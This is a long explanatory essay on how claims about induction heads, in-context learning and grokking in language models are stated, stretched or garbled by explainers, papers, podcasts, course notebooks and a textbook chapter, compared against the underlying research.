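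Transformer Math's undated page *Induction Heads & ICL* states the claim at different strengths. According to its subtitle, GPT learns to copy patterns and "that single circuit explains in-context learning". In the text, induction heads "may be" the source of a large fraction of in-context learning, "possibly the majority". A table further down separates the causal evidence in small models without MLPs from the correlational evidence in larger ones. The page includes an accurate summary, but its subtitle presents a possible contribution as a complete explanation.

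The page ends with takeaways under the heading "What to remember for interviews". One is that induction heads account for "roughly 50%" of in-context learning performance "across 16 models studied". The paper covers 34 models and gives no such percentage. As evidence that ablating induction heads makes in-context learning collapse, the same takeaway cites a rise in loss on repeated random sequences from 0.1 to 2.3. The probability of the correct token therefore drops from about 90 to 10 per cent. But the test is almost circular, because researchers identify induction heads by their ability to continue repeated random sequences, and removing them is very likely to hurt that ability. The result doesn't show that the model loses most of what it gains from context in ordinary text.

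Specialists also restate the claim in different ways. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, write in a footnote that Olsson and colleagues "claim" induction heads "are primarily responsible" for in-context learning. They leave out the hedge and the size of the models. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, narrow the scope instead. They describe the earlier work as a study of "small attention-only models (1-3 layers)", although it also covered models with up to 40 layers. This understates the original evidence and exaggerates the contrast with their own larger models.

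### Few-shot learning depends more on other heads

Before Yin and Steinhardt's study, researchers had found another kind of head that matters for few-shot learning, called a function-vector head. These heads carry a compact representation of the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate, roughly "name the capital" if the examples pair countries with capitals. When researchers add this representation to the model's computation on a prompt without useful examples, the model can often still do the task.

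To find these heads, Yin and Steinhardt shuffled the answers in the examples so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on unshuffled prompts and measured how much more probable the correct answer became. They used this change as the head's function-vector score, alongside its induction score, and compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

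At first, ablating induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than ablating random heads, as earlier studies had found. But a head's induction and function-vector scores are correlated. In most of the models, the top function-vector heads had higher induction scores than about 90 to 95 per cent of all heads. An ablation that targets induction heads can therefore remove function-vector heads by accident.

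Yin and Steinhardt repeated the ablation but spared the 2 per cent of heads with the highest function-vector scores. In models with over a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads then did about as little damage as removing random ones. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy a lot. In their smallest model, the two kinds of head had similar effects, although they describe the greater importance of function-vector heads in their introduction as "consistent in all 12 models".

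They also repeated the ablations with the loss-based measure from the 2022 paper, which they call token-loss difference. In models with over 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads now had a larger effect than ablating function-vector heads, though the gap shrank as the models grew. Much of the apparent conflict with the earlier paper therefore comes from using the same name for two different abilities.

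In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) report results that suggest a somewhat larger role for induction heads. They trained models with up to a billion parameters on ordinary text, and for some models they added short, repeating sequences of random tokens. The added sequences made induction heads more active but did not reliably improve few-shot performance. The largest models averaged 24.3 on 14 benchmarks with the best mix and 24.2 with ordinary text alone.

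Even so, ablating the top 2 per cent of induction heads in each layer did more harm than ablating the same number of random heads. The relative harm was greatest in the models trained only on ordinary text. Yin and Steinhardt saw a similar effect before they excluded function-vector heads from the ablation, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict. Sabry and Belz also cite work by Crosbie and Shutova, in which removing a small fraction of induction heads cut few-shot gains by up to about 32 per cent. That figure is for abstract pattern tasks, where one would expect pattern-matching heads to be especially useful.

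### Copying words and copying meanings

Olsson and colleagues had suggested that induction heads might also work with similar tokens instead of identical ones, which would let them translate. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), Feucht, Todd and colleagues found that exact and meaning-based copying depend largely on different heads. Token induction heads copy one token at a time, while concept induction heads copy the meaning of a whole word, even when it spans several tokens.

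Feucht and colleagues looked for concept heads using words that a model splits into several tokens. For example, a model may read "cardinals" as "card" and "inals". They patched a head's output into a new context and checked which tokens became more likely. A head that copies single tokens should make only the next token more likely. If a head also makes the token after that more likely, it probably carries information about the whole word.

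They then ablated each kind of head in Llama-2-7b. Without its token induction heads, the model became very bad at copying nonsense but could still translate lists of words fairly well. Without its concept induction heads, it could copy nonsense but lost much of its ability to translate or to give synonyms and antonyms. It could copy ordinary English words in either case, presumably because either kind of head can copy them.

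After Feucht and colleagues ablated 32 token induction heads, the model often paraphrased longer passages that it would normally have repeated exactly. In one case, it changed "in many cases" to "many times" in a sentence from a novel. Exact copying and predicting what content comes next are separate abilities in this model, and only exact copying depends on the heads that best fit the original definition.

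### Training a model to copy less

Ablations show which heads a finished model uses, but a head could also matter by helping other abilities develop during training. Yin and Steinhardt found some evidence for this. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which then fell. They suggest that induction heads may be an early version of function-vector heads, but note that some function-vector heads never had high induction scores.

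*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) tested the connection by training two one-billion-parameter models, one normally and one with a method called HAPAX. HAPAX ignores the loss on any token that completes a pair seen earlier in the text. If "Tim Berg" appears twice, for example, the model isn't trained to predict the second "Berg". This excluded 31.7 per cent of the tokens from the loss.

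By the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy on repeated random tokens was 66 per cent lower than the normal model's. The loss of training signal alone can't explain this. Şahin and colleagues trained a control model for 5,000 steps, ignoring the same number of tokens but choosing them at random. Its accuracy was 93.5 per cent, compared with 93.7 for the normal model and 13.3 for HAPAX at the same step. Only one of the 128 heads in the HAPAX model ever had a prefix-matching score above 0.8, compared with 12 in the normal model, and the sudden phase change disappeared.

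Şahin and colleagues then tested both models on 34 tasks that require the model to come up with its own answer, such as completing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt" with "Cairo". Average accuracy was 19.5 per cent for HAPAX and 20.6 for the normal model. But some tasks have only a few possible answers, so the correct one sometimes appears in the examples. When Şahin and colleagues excluded those cases, HAPAX scored 22.1 per cent and the normal model 15.1. Part of this gap may arise only because the normal model is more likely to copy a wrong answer from the examples. But the two models' accuracy began to rise at similar points in training, which would be surprising if few-shot learning could not begin before the phase change.

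The loss-based score, by contrast, improved suddenly in the normal model and got worse over time in the HAPAX model. When Şahin and colleagues calculated it only from tokens that induction couldn't predict, the sudden improvement disappeared and the two models scored about the same. So in models like these, the jump mostly reflects copying. This supports the 2022 hypothesis under its own definition of in-context learning, but weakens the case for extending it to few-shot learning.

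HAPAX reduced copying without eliminating it, so weak induction heads may still have helped. A stricter version, which also ignored pairs of very similar tokens, cut accuracy on repeated random tokens by 89 per cent. Among tasks with clear differences, it did worse than normal training on most, but better on 62 per cent when the answers were missing from the examples. Accuracy was low on some tasks even with normal training, and the main comparison used only one run of each kind. Şahin and colleagues saw similar trends in a few extra runs and in models with 2.8 billion parameters. They conclude that the link between the phase change and few-shot learning is "weaker than previously hypothesized", which is about as much as the evidence supports.

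### When induction heads form

Aoyama and colleagues studied when induction heads appear rather than what they are for. They found that the timing depends on how many sequences the model processes before each update (the batch size) and how long these sequences are (the context size), but not noticeably on the size of the model. Their formula for the number of training tokens is

N = 574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

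where B is the batch size and C the context size in tokens. Across models with between 50 million and 7 billion parameters, its predictions had a correlation of 0.986 with the observed values. For batches of 16 sequences with 1,024 tokens each, the formula gives about 46 million tokens. For batches of 1,024 sequences with 2,048 tokens each, it gives about 820 million.

The window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens in the 2022 paper therefore depends on how Anthropic trained those models. An explainer that presents it as when language models in general learn to copy broadens the claim, even if the number is right.

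The training text also has to repeat itself enough for copying to be useful. Aoyama and colleagues found no induction heads in models trained on sequences of 16 tokens or fewer, where the same pair of words rarely occurs twice. At a fixed sequence length, increasing the share of sequences with repeated pairs led to stronger induction heads. In a 2026 study cited by Şahin and colleagues, Wang and Murfet could speed up, delay or prevent the formation of induction heads in a model with 3 million parameters by giving some tokens more weight in training. These studies explain much about why the heads form, but they don't measure how much of a large model's in-context learning comes from these heads.

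### What an explainer can now say

An accurate explainer would need only a few more sentences than the popular version. In small transformers without MLPs, a two-head circuit continues repeated sequences, and ablations suggest this circuit accounts for most of why prediction improves from the beginning of a text to the end. Larger models also contain heads that copy repeated sequences, though researchers know less about how those heads work. Copying explains much of the sudden improvement in the loss-based score in models with around a billion parameters.

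The explainer should also name function-vector heads when it covers few-shot learning. They matter more than induction heads in most of the models that Yin and Steinhardt tested, and a model can learn many few-shot tasks with much weaker copying than usual. It is still unclear whether induction heads help function-vector heads develop in normal training. These experiments also don't establish what happens in the leading commercial models of 2026, which are far more capable than any model tested.

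## How induction heads and grokking came to be treated as one phenomenon

Induction heads appear suddenly during training. In grokking, a model suddenly starts to do well on unseen data, long after it has memorised its training data. Interpretability researchers call both events phase changes, and in 2022 two researchers proposed a specific link between them, based on evidence from tiny models trained on artificial tasks. In ordinary language-model training, induction heads form under quite different conditions from those that produce grokking. Several texts still mention the two together without explaining how they are related.

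### Learning long after memorising

*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) trained small transformers on some of the entries in tables of mathematical operations and tested them on the rest. In the paper's main example, the model trained on half of a division table. It got nearly all of these entries right within 1,000 training steps, but made almost no progress on the other half until about step 100,000 and needed close to a million steps to do as well there.

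Power and colleagues use the word "grokking" in two ways. In their list of contributions, it means generalisation that begins "long after severely overfitting", when a model has fitted its training data but does badly on other data. In the abstract, it means the discovery of a pattern, which "can happen well past the point of overfitting". That makes the delay optional, so almost any sudden discovery of a pattern would qualify, including the formation of induction heads. Later researchers usually require the delay. In an appendix to *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues state that it isn't grokking if training and test loss improve together from the start.

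Their standard case is addition modulo 113, which means subtracting 113 from any sum that reaches it, so 100 + 50 gives 37. Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, about 3,800 pairs, and tested it on the rest. Each step used every training pair, so one step was one epoch (a full pass through the training data).

They also used weight decay, a form of regularisation that pulls a model's parameters towards zero. Regularisation methods push a model towards simpler solutions. At their settings, including a weight decay of 1, each parameter shrinks by 0.1 per cent per step unless the training signal counteracts this, so a useless parameter would lose about 63 per cent of its value over 1,000 steps.

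The network soon answers every training pair correctly, but its loss on unseen pairs is higher than the 4.73 (the natural logarithm of 113) it would get from a blind guess. On AXRP, Nanda explained that matching a blind guess requires spreading probability evenly over all the answers, which training never teaches the model to do for unseen pairs. After around 10,000 epochs, test accuracy climbs to nearly 100 per cent.

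Nanda and colleagues complain that people often describe the model as generalising after it has reached zero training loss. By then it gets every training pair right, but its loss is still above zero because it never gives the right answer a probability of exactly 1. Changing its solution can therefore still lower the loss.

Grokking depends heavily on the training settings. When Nanda and colleagues trained on 60 per cent of the pairs or more, the network generalised immediately. With 10 or 20 per cent, it had not generalised after 40,000 epochs. Without regularisation, it never grokked. In an appendix heading, they write that regularisation and limited data "are necessary for grokking", but they make clear in the main text that this holds only for their own networks. Power and colleagues had used no weight decay in their main illustration of grokking.

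The same appendix contains a mistake that even a careful reader could repeat. Nanda and colleagues write that weaker weight decay slows grokking, but the figures they give show the opposite, with grokking taking about 3,000 epochs at a weight decay of 0.3 and 20,000 at 3.0. They probably swapped the numbers. Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, found that the time to grok fell from 1,090 to 83 epochs as weight decay rose from 0.1 to 2.0.

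### Addition on a clock

Nanda and colleagues worked out how the trained network adds. It represents each number as a rotation, as if on a clock face with 113 hours. Moving the hand 100 hours and then 50 more takes it once round the face and leaves it at 37, so the full turn subtracts 113.

The network's first layer stores the cosine and sine of the angle for each number, which is easy because there are only 113 values to memorise. The attention and MLP layers then add the two angles, using the identity cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y* and the matching one for sines. For each possible answer *c*, the output layer subtracts the angle for *c* from this sum and takes the cosine of the result. The right answer leaves an angle of zero or a full turn, so it scores 1.

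One clock is not enough, because the wrong answer 38 would leave the hand only one hour from the start and score 0.998. The network therefore uses five clocks, on which adding 1 moves the hand by 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 hours. On these clocks, 38 scores 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97, a total of about −2. The right answer scores 1 on each, a total of 5. The real network gives the clocks unequal weight, but the clocks separate the answers in the same way.

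The evidence for this algorithm is unusually strong. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five clocks' frequencies from the output, performance fell to chance. Removing everything else instead improved performance, cutting the loss by 70 per cent. Networks trained from other random starting points used different frequencies but the same method.

"Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability" identifies the algorithm a small network learns for modular addition, then uses that knowledge to track how the algorithm develops during training. It measures how well the network would perform with only the frequencies the algorithm uses, and how much worse it would do on the training pairs without them.

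| Epochs | Phase | Training loss | Test loss | Inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Memorisation | Falls | High | It hardly uses the clocks. |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Circuit formation | Low | High | It relies more and more on the clocks. |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Cleanup | Low | Drops suddenly | Weight decay removes the memorised answers. |

The jump in test accuracy comes during cleanup, when the network removes memorised answers that had been masking the correct solution. Nanda and colleagues conclude that grokking is gradual, even though test accuracy jumps. On AXRP, Nanda went further, saying that the correct solution "was there all along", although by the paper's measurements it took about 8,000 epochs to form. He also said that they had not rigorously explained why the last step is so sudden, and that the correct solution still improves somewhat during cleanup. In their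 survey, Barez and colleagues change the order slightly, linking the jump to the switch from memorised answers to the correct solution and placing the removal of the memorised answers after it.

The measurements can't yet forecast grokking, because researchers have to understand the finished algorithm before they can take the measurements. Nanda mentioned a rough attempt on the podcast, in which he used the state of one run at epoch 8,000 to predict that it would grok at epoch 11,000. It grokked at about 10,500, but the method worked only when he also used data from later in the run, which a real forecaster would not have.

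### What separates grokking from induction heads

| | Grokking on modular addition | Induction heads in language models |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The same 3,800 or so pairs, thousands of times | Mostly new text at every step |
| Training and test loss | Far apart for thousands of epochs | Fall together |
| Regularisation | Needed in the networks of Nanda and colleagues | Not part of the equation that predicts the timing |
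| Timing | Long after memorisation | Early in training |

A gap between training and test loss distinguishes grokking from the formation of induction heads. For about 8,000 epochs, the modular-addition network does almost perfectly on its training pairs and terribly on the rest. A language model on its first pass through a large body of text can hardly show such a gap. It has not seen most passages before, so its training loss already measures how well it handles new text.

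Repetition is a likely source of confusion because it matters in both cases but means different things. Researchers studying grokking train a model on the same examples repeatedly. Induction heads depend on repetition *within* a text, such as a surname that appears twice, and can form even if the model never sees the same text again.

The evidence on regularisation is weaker than the table may suggest. The equation by Aoyama and colleagues works without weight decay, but weight decay could still affect induction heads.

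### A recipe for grokking

The grokking paper began as a 2022 post by two of its authors, the same post in which they called induction heads the main mechanism of in-context learning. They had noticed that a model with plenty of modular-addition data still learned suddenly, but with no gap between training and test loss, so a shortage of data couldn't explain the suddenness. Under the heading "Grokking = Phase Changes + Regularisation + Limited Data", they proposed that any task a model learns suddenly will show grokking if researchers limit the data and add regularisation.

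They tested this on three more tasks, one of them designed for induction heads. In that task, the model is given random tokens, such as 7 2 8 3 1 9 3 8 3 1 9 9 2 5, where 8 3 1 9 occurs twice, and has to predict the repeated part. A two-layer model without MLPs can do this with the standard induction circuit.

When the model was trained on new sequences at every step, its training and test loss fell together in a sudden drop. When it was trained on the same 512 sequences throughout, it memorised them first and generalised suddenly much later. The other two tasks gave similar results: adding five-digit numbers, where the model grokked after training on only 700 of the ten billion possible pairs, and picking out the one token in a sequence that belonged to a special set.

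Induction heads and grokking are linked, since researchers can make a model grok a task that calls for an induction circuit. But depending on the data, the model can also learn the same task with no sign of grokking. This evidence supports the claim that a model can grok induction, but not the broader claim that induction heads form by grokking.

The amount of data also needed careful tuning. The figure of 700 came from a trial-and-error search for the point where generalising becomes slightly easier than memorising. With too little data, a model only memorises. Yet the later paper calls restricting the data "necessary and sufficient" for grokking on the repeated-sequence task, after testing one restricted amount. Restricting the data can't be sufficient in general, because the modular-addition network failed to grok when trained on 10 or 20 per cent of the pairs.

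The formula is also better at describing how to produce grokking than at defining it. The network in the main illustration in the paper by Power and colleagues was trained without weight decay, so at least one of the formula's terms isn't always needed. Anyone who remembers only the first term is left with "grokking = phase changes", and since induction heads are a famous example of a phase change, that reader can easily treat induction heads and grokking as the same thing.

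### Which claims survived peer review

The post labelled its claims by confidence. The authors were confident in the experimental results, but called the extension to realistic models "more speculative". They warned that their explanation of grokking "could easily be totally wrong".

That explanation relies on the fact that a circuit's parts may be useless on their own. On random tokens, a previous-token head helps only if an induction head uses its output, and the induction head needs that output to work. At first, each part is so weak that improving the other hardly reduces the loss. As one improves, the other becomes more useful, so learning speeds up. Memorising doesn't need parts to work together like this, so a model with limited data memorises first. The post also suggested that phase changes are everywhere, and that a large model's loss falls smoothly only because it is the sum of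 many small, sudden drops at different times.

Nanda and his co-authors used the lottery ticket hypothesis to explain how the parts get started. The hypothesis is that a network's random starting parameters already contain useful fragments. On AXRP, Filan objected that people often cite the original lottery ticket paper for more than it showed. As he remembered it, the researchers had picked out the parameters that ended up largest after training, reset them to their starting values, and found that this smaller network could be trained by itself. They had not shown that training merely uncovers a ready-made circuit. Nanda replied that he had not properly read the lottery ticket paper when he wrote the first version of his own. The published appendix still favours the lottery ticket explanation.

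Nanda said that peer review made the paper clearer but pushed some of the more interesting speculation into an appendix. He said on AXRP that preparing the paper for submission meant thinking hard about "crafting a narrative". Readers of the post and readers of the paper would therefore have learned different things.

| Claim | In the post | In the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Grokking is closely related to phase changes | The "most important claim" | Mostly in the appendices |
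| Circuits form suddenly because their parts depend on each other | Speculation in the main text | A "hypothesis" in an appendix |
| The repeated-sequence model forms an induction circuit | Stated, but a footnote says nobody had verified it | Stated as fact in a caption |

The main text of the paper covers the modular-addition algorithm and the measurements that track it. It doesn't discuss induction heads, so readers who stop before the appendices won't find the link between induction heads and grokking.

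In the last row of the table, a caveat from an informal post is missing from the later peer-reviewed paper. According to the footnote, the model must be combining heads across layers in some way, because a single head couldn't do the task. This is a good reason to expect an induction circuit. But the appendix describing the experiment reports no check for one, and in its caption the sudden drop "corresponds to the model forming induction heads".

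### How other texts connect the two

Much of the association comes from the shared name "phase change", which Nanda's glossary uses for both induction heads and grokking. Aoyama (2026) notes that researchers "sometimes" call the emergence of induction heads a phase change or phase transition. Demidov and Goswami's Bau Lab chapter describes "a phase change early in training". In the 2025 textbook chapter *Induction heads* (not the illustrated guide of the same name), Taras Tsugrii promises to explain "how induction heads emerge suddenly during training" and labels this a "phase transition". These descriptions are fair, and none of them implies that the model memorised anything first.

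Transformer Math also uses "phase transition", but says that GPT learns to copy patterns "mid-training". Olsson and colleagues had found that this happens early in training. The change is small, but it makes induction heads sound more like grokking, where the jump comes late.

The podcast episode covers the induction-heads paper and the grokking paper in turn and connects the two topics more directly. When Filan asked why grokking is sudden, Nanda hypothesized that all circuits form as phase transitions, with induction heads as the "canonical example". He added, "I don't particularly claim this is universal". A listener could easily misremember this as a claim that induction heads explain grokking, but Nanda offered them only as an example of a similar process.

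Verma describes grokking in one sentence and begins the next with "Similarly, the formation of induction heads". This compares the two phenomena, and the paper later discusses them under separate headings. The second sentence contains a clearer error. In it, Verma says Olsson and colleagues saw the phase change in systems of "70B+" parameters, but their largest model had about 13 billion. Verma also says that a four-layer set-up for addition modulo 97 follows a baseline used by Nanda and colleagues, who used one layer and a modulus of 113.

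Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, comes closer to merging induction heads and grokking. He calls several developments in training "different windows into the same fundamental underlying process". His list includes the formation of circuits and sudden new abilities, but not grokking, which he covers separately in the next section. The process he means is the search for better algorithms during training. That description fits nearly everything a network learns, so readers learn little from it about grokking in particular.

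The blog post *Inside the Mind of Machines* has "Induction Heads, Grokking, and Memorization" in its title, though listing induction heads and grokking together isn't a claim that they are the same. The post opens with a student who memorises facts until one day "something clicks". This description fits grokking much better than induction heads, which don't need a memorising stage.

Grokking can also be taught on its own. Kolber (2025), in *Grokking*, a set of 51 slides from Heidelberg University, covers two papers without mentioning induction heads. He correctly defines grokking as generalising long after reaching perfect training accuracy, but he misdescribes one of the tests. Nanda and colleagues test the clocks alone by setting all frequencies except the key ones to zero, while his slide says to set the key frequencies to zero. The next slide contrasts this with a test that removes the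 key frequencies, so an attentive student could notice the error.

These wordings mostly present induction heads and grokking together under a shared name, with one serious hypothesis behind the pairing. None states that induction heads form by grokking, or that grokking is the formation of induction heads, so readers have to infer this themselves. Other texts may well conflate the two outright. An explainer could prevent the confusion with one sentence saying that induction heads normally form without a long period of memorising.

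### Other explanations of grokking

Even for modular addition, researchers still disagree about why grokking happens. One account, which Barez and colleagues attribute to Varma and colleagues, resembles the explanation in the 2023 paper. In this account, a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit compete, and weight decay favours whichever gives confident answers with smaller parameters. Varma and colleagues used it to predict two new effects and then observed both. In ungrokking, a model that has generalised returns to memorising when training continues on much less data. In semi-grokking, the late improvement stops partway.

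Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, explain the delay by the overall size of the parameters instead of by circuits. Plotted against parameter size, training loss is L-shaped, falling and then staying low, while test loss is U-shaped, with its lowest point at a middling size. A network that starts with large parameters can fit its training data straight away, but its test loss stays high until weight decay shrinks the parameters to that middling size.

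Liu and colleagues used this idea to remove grokking from algorithmic tasks and to induce it on images, language and molecules. Barez and colleagues report that grokking "occurs beyond algorithmic tasks", which is accurate but could suggest that it occurred on those other tasks without being induced. A small model that researchers have made to grok a language task also isn't evidence about how developers' language models learn.

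In a third account, the network first fits the data while barely changing its internal features, which researchers call lazy learning, and only later learns useful ones. *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* questions this for transformers, because features changed continuously throughout training. It also reports that the position of layer normalisation, a rescaling step, strongly affects how fast a transformer groks. Verma cites a 2026 study that found architecture less important than regularisation and optimisation. Both results can be true, since the position of layer normalisation could have a strong effect and still matter less than regularisation and optimisation.

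Some researchers once thought grokking might be peculiar to transformers, but *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) says that examples in other networks "quickly overturned" this view. Verma has since found the same dependence on weight decay in three architectures without standard attention. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023), Miller, O'Neill and Bui produced grokking in linear regression, which has no layers or attention heads. Grokking therefore doesn't require an induction circuit, or any circuit. Parts that depend on each other, the 2022 explanation, may be why a transformer groks, but they can't be the only possible cause.

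A network can also lose its high accuracy after the three phases usually described. Of 20 runs that Verma continued for 20,000 epochs, four failed to keep it. A course that stops at cleanup, the last of these phases, gives the impression that a network which has grokked will stay that way.

### Grokking in language-model training

Kendiukhov writes that recent work has "demonstrated grokking during large-scale LLM pretraining", with different abilities grokking at different times. He gives no reference, model or definition in that passage, so it's unclear which sense of the word he means. Under the strict definition, the researchers would need to show that a model fitted particular training examples long before it improved on new examples of the same kind. A sudden rise on a benchmark would not be enough, because any phase change can produce one.

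If different abilities grok at different times, a large model's overall loss could still fall smoothly, as the 2022 post suggested for phase changes in general. But induction heads would be poor candidates for this kind of grokking because they form very early in training, when the model has seen most of its training text no more than once and has had little chance to memorise it.

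## What courses and notebooks do to a claim

Learners who find an induction head themselves in a notebook will feel surer of the result than those who only read about one. But the course author chose the exercise because it works. It usually involves one small model and an artificial input, and it ends when the expected pattern appears. Learners can therefore come away believing more than the exercise showed, even if every sentence in it is accurate.

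### Choosing an exercise that works

*How ARENA course material gets made*, a post by someone who wrote much of that material, describes replicating a paper's results and then turning the code into exercises. The writer thinks each section should end with "some satisfying results", ideally a plot or output from a language model, and that the exercises shouldn't need much computing power. These are sensible rules for keeping students motivated, but they favour findings that show up quickly and clearly in a small model.

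Courses and notebooks also affect which methods students learn. In a footnote to one post, the author explains that one method seemed unsatisfying to implement because it was "high on rigour". The post calls this method causal tracing, but the footnote mentions Redwood's work on a bracket-checking model, so the author probably meant causal scrubbing. In causal scrubbing, researchers take every part of a computation that an explanation treats as unimportant, replace its values with those from another randomly chosen input, and measure how much of the model's performance remains. It is one of the stricter ways to test whether an explanation is complete.

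StefanHex makes a similar choice in a LessWrong tutorial. The task is to complete "Her name was Alex Hart. When Alex" with "Hart". Activation patching in GPT-2 shows the relevant information moving between words in several layers. StefanHex calls the behaviour "kind-of smeared over multiple layers" and switches to a two-layer model "to make our life simpler". In the smaller model, one head in each layer is responsible for most of the behaviour, and the tutorial ends with a simple induction circuit. StefanHex is open about the reason for the switch, but learners spend most of their time on the model that fits the textbook explanation.

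### Finding an induction head

ARENA's notebook 1.2 introduces induction heads, a topic many learners start with. For example, BlueDot's online course unit *Transformers and Mechanistic Interpretability* includes an induction-heads notebook in its main resources and makes the notebooks on grokking and the indirect-object circuit optional.

arena-in-12-weeks' *Introduction to mechanistic interpretability*, a companion lesson to the ARENA notebook, goes through the exercise step by step. Learners use TransformerLens, a software library that lets them record and change a model's activations. They load a trained model with two layers of 12 attention heads and no MLPs, which leaves its attention circuits "unusually exposed". The model also handles word positions in an unusual way, which makes induction heads form two to three times earlier in training.

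Learners generate a block of random tokens and give the model two copies in a row. The model predicts the second copy much better than the first, so it must be using the first copy.

They then look for the heads responsible. Suppose the block has 20 tokens and comes after a start marker at position 0. The first copy fills positions 1 to 20, and the second fills positions 21 to 40. Position 25 repeats the token at position 5, so an induction head there should attend to position 6, which holds the token that came next in the first copy. Position 6 is 19 positions back, and the distance is the same throughout the second copy, so the head's attention weights form a diagonal stripe on a plot.

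The induction score, like the prefix-matching score that Olsson and colleagues used, is the average attention weight on these targets. A head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.03. In this model, two heads in the second layer, 1.4 and 1.10, usually score high. The code prints the highest-scoring head as the "best candidate" even if the model has no induction heads, so learners need to check its score too.

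| What the learner finds | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The loss is much lower on the second copy. | The model uses the first copy. | Which components are responsible |
| Head 1.4 has a high induction score. | The head attends to the right token on this input. | Whether its output makes that token more likely |
| Ablating the head raises the loss on the second copy. | The model relies on the head for this input. | Where the head gets its information, and what it does in ordinary text |

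The companion lesson doesn't require the later part of the notebook that covers ablation, so learners who do only the assigned work stop at the high induction score. The lesson warns that the score measures only where a head attends, and that head 1.4 may attend mostly to the first token in ordinary prose.

arena-in-12-weeks' *Opening the box*, another version of the lesson, makes the same parts of the notebook its core work but describes the result more boldly. Here, seeing the stripe and the drop in loss is the learner's first "I found the mechanism" moment. Elsewhere in the lesson, the text says correctly that it takes an intervention to establish what a head does. The introduction also promises that learners can find the two heads responsible in GPT-2, although the core exercise looks for them in the two-layer model.

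A learner who used ARENA's material for a similar exercise posted a list of lessons titled *Find the induction heads in GPT-2*. One lesson is "How to reverse engineer the model's behavior", and the next describes the method as checking attention patterns and measuring how much each head contributes to the prediction. Finding a head this way is a good start, but reverse engineering would also require working out how the head computes its output. One person's notes can't show what learners usually conclude, but after a successful exercise it's easy to conclude that you have reverse engineered the behavior.

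### What random tokens hide

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* reports a test of the standard explanation in a similar model, with two layers of eight heads and no MLPs. The researchers used ordinary web text and looked only at predictions after tokens where induction tends to help. When they replaced the induction heads' outputs with outputs from unrelated text, the loss rose from 0.160 to 0.213.

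They then restored only the information that the heads need according to the standard explanation. If the explanation had been complete, the loss would have returned to 0.160, but it recovered only 35 per cent of the difference. The part about what the heads copy recovered 90 per cent when tested alone. The weakest part was the assumption that what a head looks for depends only on the current token, which recovered 51 per cent. The heads also used the two tokens before the current one and information from other heads in the first layer. An explanation that allowed for most of this recovered 89 per cent.

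Before revealing the result, these researchers asked some of the people who wrote the 2022 induction-heads paper to guess it, and the guesses were roughly right. Specialists evidently knew that the two-head explanation was a simplification, but a learner who has only seen it work on random tokens has little reason to suspect this.

Repeating the block only once also hides differences between heads. In *Not induction heads created equal*, Saanum (2025) gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model a phrase from *Richard III* repeated seven times. One induction head attended mostly to the most recent repetition, another to the first, and a third about equally to all of them. With only one earlier copy to attend to, the three heads would have looked much more alike.

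### A textbook chapter compared with the research

In the textbook chapter *Induction heads*, Taras Tsugrii puts a circuit through five checks, including ablation and patching, and concludes, "This is a fully reverse-engineered circuit." The results are given as precise numbers, such as a fall in accuracy from 87 to 23 per cent when head 2.3 is ablated. Near the end, in a box headed "Honest Assessment", Tsugrii explains that the accuracy numbers are illustrative and don't come from a single definitive study. Tsugrii also doesn't name the model that contains these heads. The checks are a good guide to what evidence for a circuit would look like, but they can't show that anyone has fully explained one. The standard explanation was far from complete in the causal-scrubbing experiment, which used a real model.

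The box also lists as an open question how much in-context learning comes from induction heads. Earlier in the chapter, Tsugrii called them "the primary mechanism for few-shot learning in transformers" and credited them with much of GPT-4's ability to learn from three examples. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* provides some support for this. When Crosbie and Shutova ablated a small share of the induction heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, the models did little better on language tasks with examples than without. But Yin and Steinhardt found that an ablation like this can accidentally remove function-vector heads, and neither study tested GPT-4.

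One of Tsugrii's examples also stretches the definition of induction. The prompt pairs capitals with countries and ends with Madrid, so the model should answer "Spain". Tsugrii attributes this to "detecting a repeated token and retrieving what followed it previously". But "Spain" doesn't appear earlier in the prompt, so the model can't retrieve it from there.

To show how suddenly induction heads appear, Tsugrii writes that Anthropic researchers tracked a small model during training, and gives these figures without a source:

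| Training steps | 0 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 15,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction score | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| In-context learning accuracy | 20% | 21% | 22% | 72% | 85% |

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by loss instead of accuracy, so their results are hard to compare with a fourfold rise in accuracy, but they seem less dramatic. The figures in the table may also be illustrative, since the note in the box covers the chapter's accuracy numbers in general. But readers reach the table long before the box and will probably assume the figures are Anthropic's data.

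The chapter also makes a more technical mistake in explaining the mechanism. Tsugrii writes that the first layer records "what follows each token". Attention heads in these models can't attend to later tokens, so a head can't record at "the" that "quick" comes next, but it can record at "quick" that "the" came before. Tsugrii gets this right in a short summary, but makes a similar mistake in the instructions for finding induction heads, telling readers to look for heads that attend to an earlier position when the tokens *before* the two positions match. A short repeated sequence shows why this fails.

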